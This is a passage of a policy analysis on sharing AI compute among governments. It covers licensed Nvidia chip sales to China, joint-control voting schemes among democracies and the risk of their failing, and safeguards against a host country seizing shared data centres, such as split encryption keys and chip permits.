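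Few chips reached China at first. In July the official in charge of export controls told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had arrived (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). Beijing was hesitant too. Analysts cited by Feng (2026), in *Game-changer?*, thought it was allowing limited purchases to ease a shortage of training chips while still aiming for self-sufficiency. By August ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 chips, according to Reuters' *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). Each company's American licence reportedly covered up to 100,000, but most of those had to stay outside mainland China, according to James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*.

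On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips of this generation in the quarter to 25 October but had stopped shipping them. She did not explain why or say whether the halt was permanent. At an assumed price of $30,000 each, the sales come to about 80,000 chips, which is 0.4% of the world's compute at the end of 2025 and about an eighth of Epoch AI's median estimate of the compute smuggled into China.

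The US or Chinese government could stop Nvidia's chip sales to China at any time, so these sales could not have given China a secure share of compute. To balance a failed American government, China would need chips from its own factories, and Huawei's output is still a small fraction of Nvidia's.

### Joint control

Joint control means that several governments must agree before shared compute is used. Spreading compute among separate holders lowers the risk that failed governments dominate but raises the risk that at least one causes harm, and joint control could lower the first risk without raising the second. Suppose five democracies share nearly all the compute outside China and decide by majority vote. If each has an independent 10% chance of failure, there is a 0.86% chance that at least three fail and control the vote. Five separate holders would face the same domination risk, but there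 would be a 41% chance that at least one failed, and any failed government could cause harm by itself. Under joint control, the other four can outvote a single failed government.

That holds only if control of the machines depends on the votes. If the host can seize the site, the risk is the 10% chance that the host fails plus a small chance that the other members take over the vote. The total is 10.3%, slightly higher than the risk of giving all the compute to one country.

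Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) considers the possibility that AI progresses so fast that the first project to build artificial general intelligence gains a decisive advantage over everyone else and becomes, in effect, a world government. If that is possible, Forethought argues that a group of democracies should run the project under an interim agreement that they must renegotiate after a fixed number of years, and that countries outside the project should share the benefits and receive credible assurances about their sovereignty.

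Each member would have a fixed, weighted share of the votes. Fixed shares prevent a country from gaining votes by growing its population, which could happen very quickly if digital people count as citizens. Weighted shares stop small countries from having far more votes per person than large ones, and make the United States more likely to join. The two aims conflict in the long run, because populations change and fixed weights stop reflecting them.

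Vote weights affect the risk a good deal. With five members, if the United States has more than a third of the votes and the other four split the rest equally, a failed American government needs only one failed partner to win a vote. The chance that at least one partner has failed is 34%, so the domination risk is 3.4%, compared with 0.86% with equal votes. Weighting by size of economy would put the United States well above a third. Phillips-Robins and colleagues quote an official American estimate of $30 trillion for the American economy and $35 trillion for its allies and partners, which would give the United States 46% of the votes. With that share and ten equal partners instead of four, the risk would rise to 6.5%, because at least one failed partner would be more likely.

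A stricter voting rule that requires four of five equal votes lowers the chance that failed governments control the project to 0.05%. But any two members can then block a decision, and there is an 8% chance that at least two fail. This matters less if the compute runs only while enough members consent, because a blocked vote then leaves the chips idle rather than in the wrong hands.

Forethought cites Intelsat, the international satellite organisation founded in 1964, as a precedent for an interim agreement. The American member initially held about 61% of the votes, and the permanent agreement ended that majority in 1973. This shows that a dominant country can give up control on schedule, but Intelsat ran telephone links and never had the power to refuse the change. A project with a decisive advantage could ignore its own expiry date, and a failed government would have a strong motive to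 do so.

Forethought would exclude autocracies, partly because giving them votes might make the project itself more authoritarian. In a survey of 24 countries, 64% of people approved of government by a strong leader or the military, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join a project. Even 31% is too high to be reassuring, and these figures measure opinion rather than the stability of governments.

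Joint control of a project strengthens the check inside it but, as Forethought partly acknowledges, weakens the checks from countries left out. Countries outside a national project could threaten war or withhold parts for making chips to get access to its models. A project that included the United States, the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea would control most of the chip supply chain, so outsiders would have much less to threaten it with. Forethought holds these conclusions weakly and does not claim they settle whether such a project would be a good idea overall.

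*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) proposes a partnership without the United States or China. Its members would be "bridge powers", countries with strong researchers and some compute but too little to build frontier models alone. They would pool chips, data and staff in a few core facilities and rely as little as possible on foreign-owned compute or compute located outside member states. The blueprint recommends quick decisions over the slow search for consensus that has held back other international projects, but it sets no voting rule.

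This is a better hedge against Washington than Carnegie's coalition because members would have their own models and operators, although they would still need American chips. But very little compute is available for it. The blueprint counts 79,000 H100-equivalents in the G7 countries other than the United States and 1,079,000 in the United States, using a database that covers only part of the world's compute. It projects five European "gigafactories" with at least 100,000 AI chips each by 2027, but in June 2026 Phillips-Robins and colleagues found that none was under construction.

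Even if all five opened by the end of 2027 with chips four times as fast as an H100, they would have about two million H100-equivalents, or under 2% of the world's stock if it keeps growing 2.5-fold a year. The partnership could keep its members supplied with AI in a crisis and give them bargaining power, but most of the world's compute would still be American. It would also add a developer to the AI race, though Abecassis and colleagues want it to compete on reliability instead of scale.

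Multi-sovereign deterrence combines joint control with the threat of sabotage. It would put most frontier compute under an international organisation that would at first make decisions much as the European Coal and Steel Community did. In the 1950s, six countries placed their coal and steel under that community's common authority. The proposal builds on the idea that states can deter one another from seeking AI dominance by threatening to disable the project of any state that tries. With shared compute, the threat would apply to a host that tried to seize the site.

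The table compares the options, again assuming that China's government has already failed and that every other government has an independent 10% chance of failing. In the joint-control rows, five democracies have equal votes over nearly all the compute outside China.

| Arrangement | Domination risk if China joins nobody | Domination risk if China joins a failed US government | Any-holder risk outside China | Compute that works against Washington's wishes | Effect on racing |
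|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly at home, or American companies in allied countries | 10% | 10% | 10% | Almost none outside China | No new developers |
| US 49%, China 10%, three allied holders 14% each | 2.7% | 10% | 34% | Some, until chips age | More rivals if allies train frontier models |
| US 47%, China 35% | 0% | 10% | 10% | China's | Much closer race |
| Joint control, host cannot seize the site | 0.9% | 0.9% | 0.9% | Nearly all, if the other members outvote Washington | Fewer rivals if it replaces national projects |
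| Joint control, host can seize the site | 10% | 10% | 10% | Only if the United States is not the host | Fewer rivals if it replaces national projects |

### Keeping a host from seizing shared compute

Joint control has the lowest risks in the table, but it also depends most on a single assumption, the chance that a failed host could seize the site. The domination risk is 1.8% if that chance is 10% and 5.6% if it is 50%.

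Host countries have seized shared assets before. In 1956 Egypt nationalised the Suez Canal Company, which was largely in British and French ownership. Most of the company's foreign pilots walked out, expecting traffic to stop, but Egypt kept the ships moving with its remaining pilots and new recruits. Britain, France and Israel then invaded, but withdrew under American pressure. A data centre is harder to run than a canal, but the host might still keep it running after foreign staff left. If the United States seized a site it hosted, no stronger country could make it give the site back.

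The simplest protection is to choose the host carefully. If the host has a 2% chance of failure and the other four members have 10% each, the risk is 2.4% even if a failed host can always seize the site. The safest hosts may be small, stable countries, but a small country could not defend the site against a failed great power, and the United States is unlikely to send most of its chips to one. A joint project that included the United States would probably keep most of its compute there, even though the US government is the one it most needs to guard against.

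Dividing the compute among the members avoids relying on one host. If each of the five members hosts a fifth, a failed government that seizes its site gets only 20%, and domination again requires three governments to fail. But a fifth is still enough for any-holder harm, so that risk returns to 41% unless the chips are useless to whoever seizes them. Abecassis and colleagues say that dividing the compute also slightly reduces performance, but they want a few core facilities mainly to bring enough talented people together.

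Encryption could make a seized site less useful. The members could encrypt the model weights and divide the key into five parts, so that any three unlock the weights and any two reveal nothing. If the data centre needed a fresh key every day, it would lose access to the model soon after three members refused to supply their parts. The chips could also require a similar permit to run, so that a host could not load an open model instead.

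A host could get around these locks, because the chips must decrypt the weights to use them and the host has physical access to the chips. Abecassis and colleagues hope that better hardware security will make physical access much harder to exploit, but RAND thinks nobody can yet protect weights from the strongest states. The main designers of advanced chips outside China are also American, so if the United States hosted the site, it could order them to open the locks. Other members would need to inspect the chip designs and take part in manufacturing.

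The members have to decide who may use a remote off switch. If any one member can shut the site down, seizing it becomes much harder, but there is a 41% chance that at least one of the five governments fails and could use the switch for blackmail. If three must agree, blackmail is unlikely, but the response is slower, and the host might cut the site's outside connections before the shutdown order arrives. A lock that stops the chips when permission runs out avoids this last problem, because a disconnected site could not renew its permission and would shut down.

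Members that supply the host could also refuse to send new chips, and even the United States depends on allied suppliers. Without new chips, a seized site's share of world compute would halve about every nine months. This threat would work well if AI dominance took years to achieve, but poorly if a few months with a powerful model were enough.

In its newsletter, Forethought suggests designing superintelligence to refuse to crush smaller countries. It argues that the United States would give up little, because it could still become as rich and secure as it liked. But a host with the weights could retrain the model to remove the refusal, so other countries would need assurance that the refusal was there and that the host could not remove it.

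Threats of sabotage are least credible against the United States, the host that matters most. Allies might disable a data centre in a small country, but attacking one in the United States would mean attacking a nuclear power that many of them rely on for defence. A cyberattack would be less dangerous than a missile strike, but a host planning a seizure would prepare for one.

Joint control could still help even if a determined host could eventually break every lock. Under national control, a government might misuse AI for months before foreign governments found out. If foreign engineers worked in the control room and other members held some of the encryption keys, the host would have to expel the engineers or break the encryption, and the other members would know within hours. They would then have clear evidence of political failure while they still had their own compute, suppliers and allies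 to respond with.
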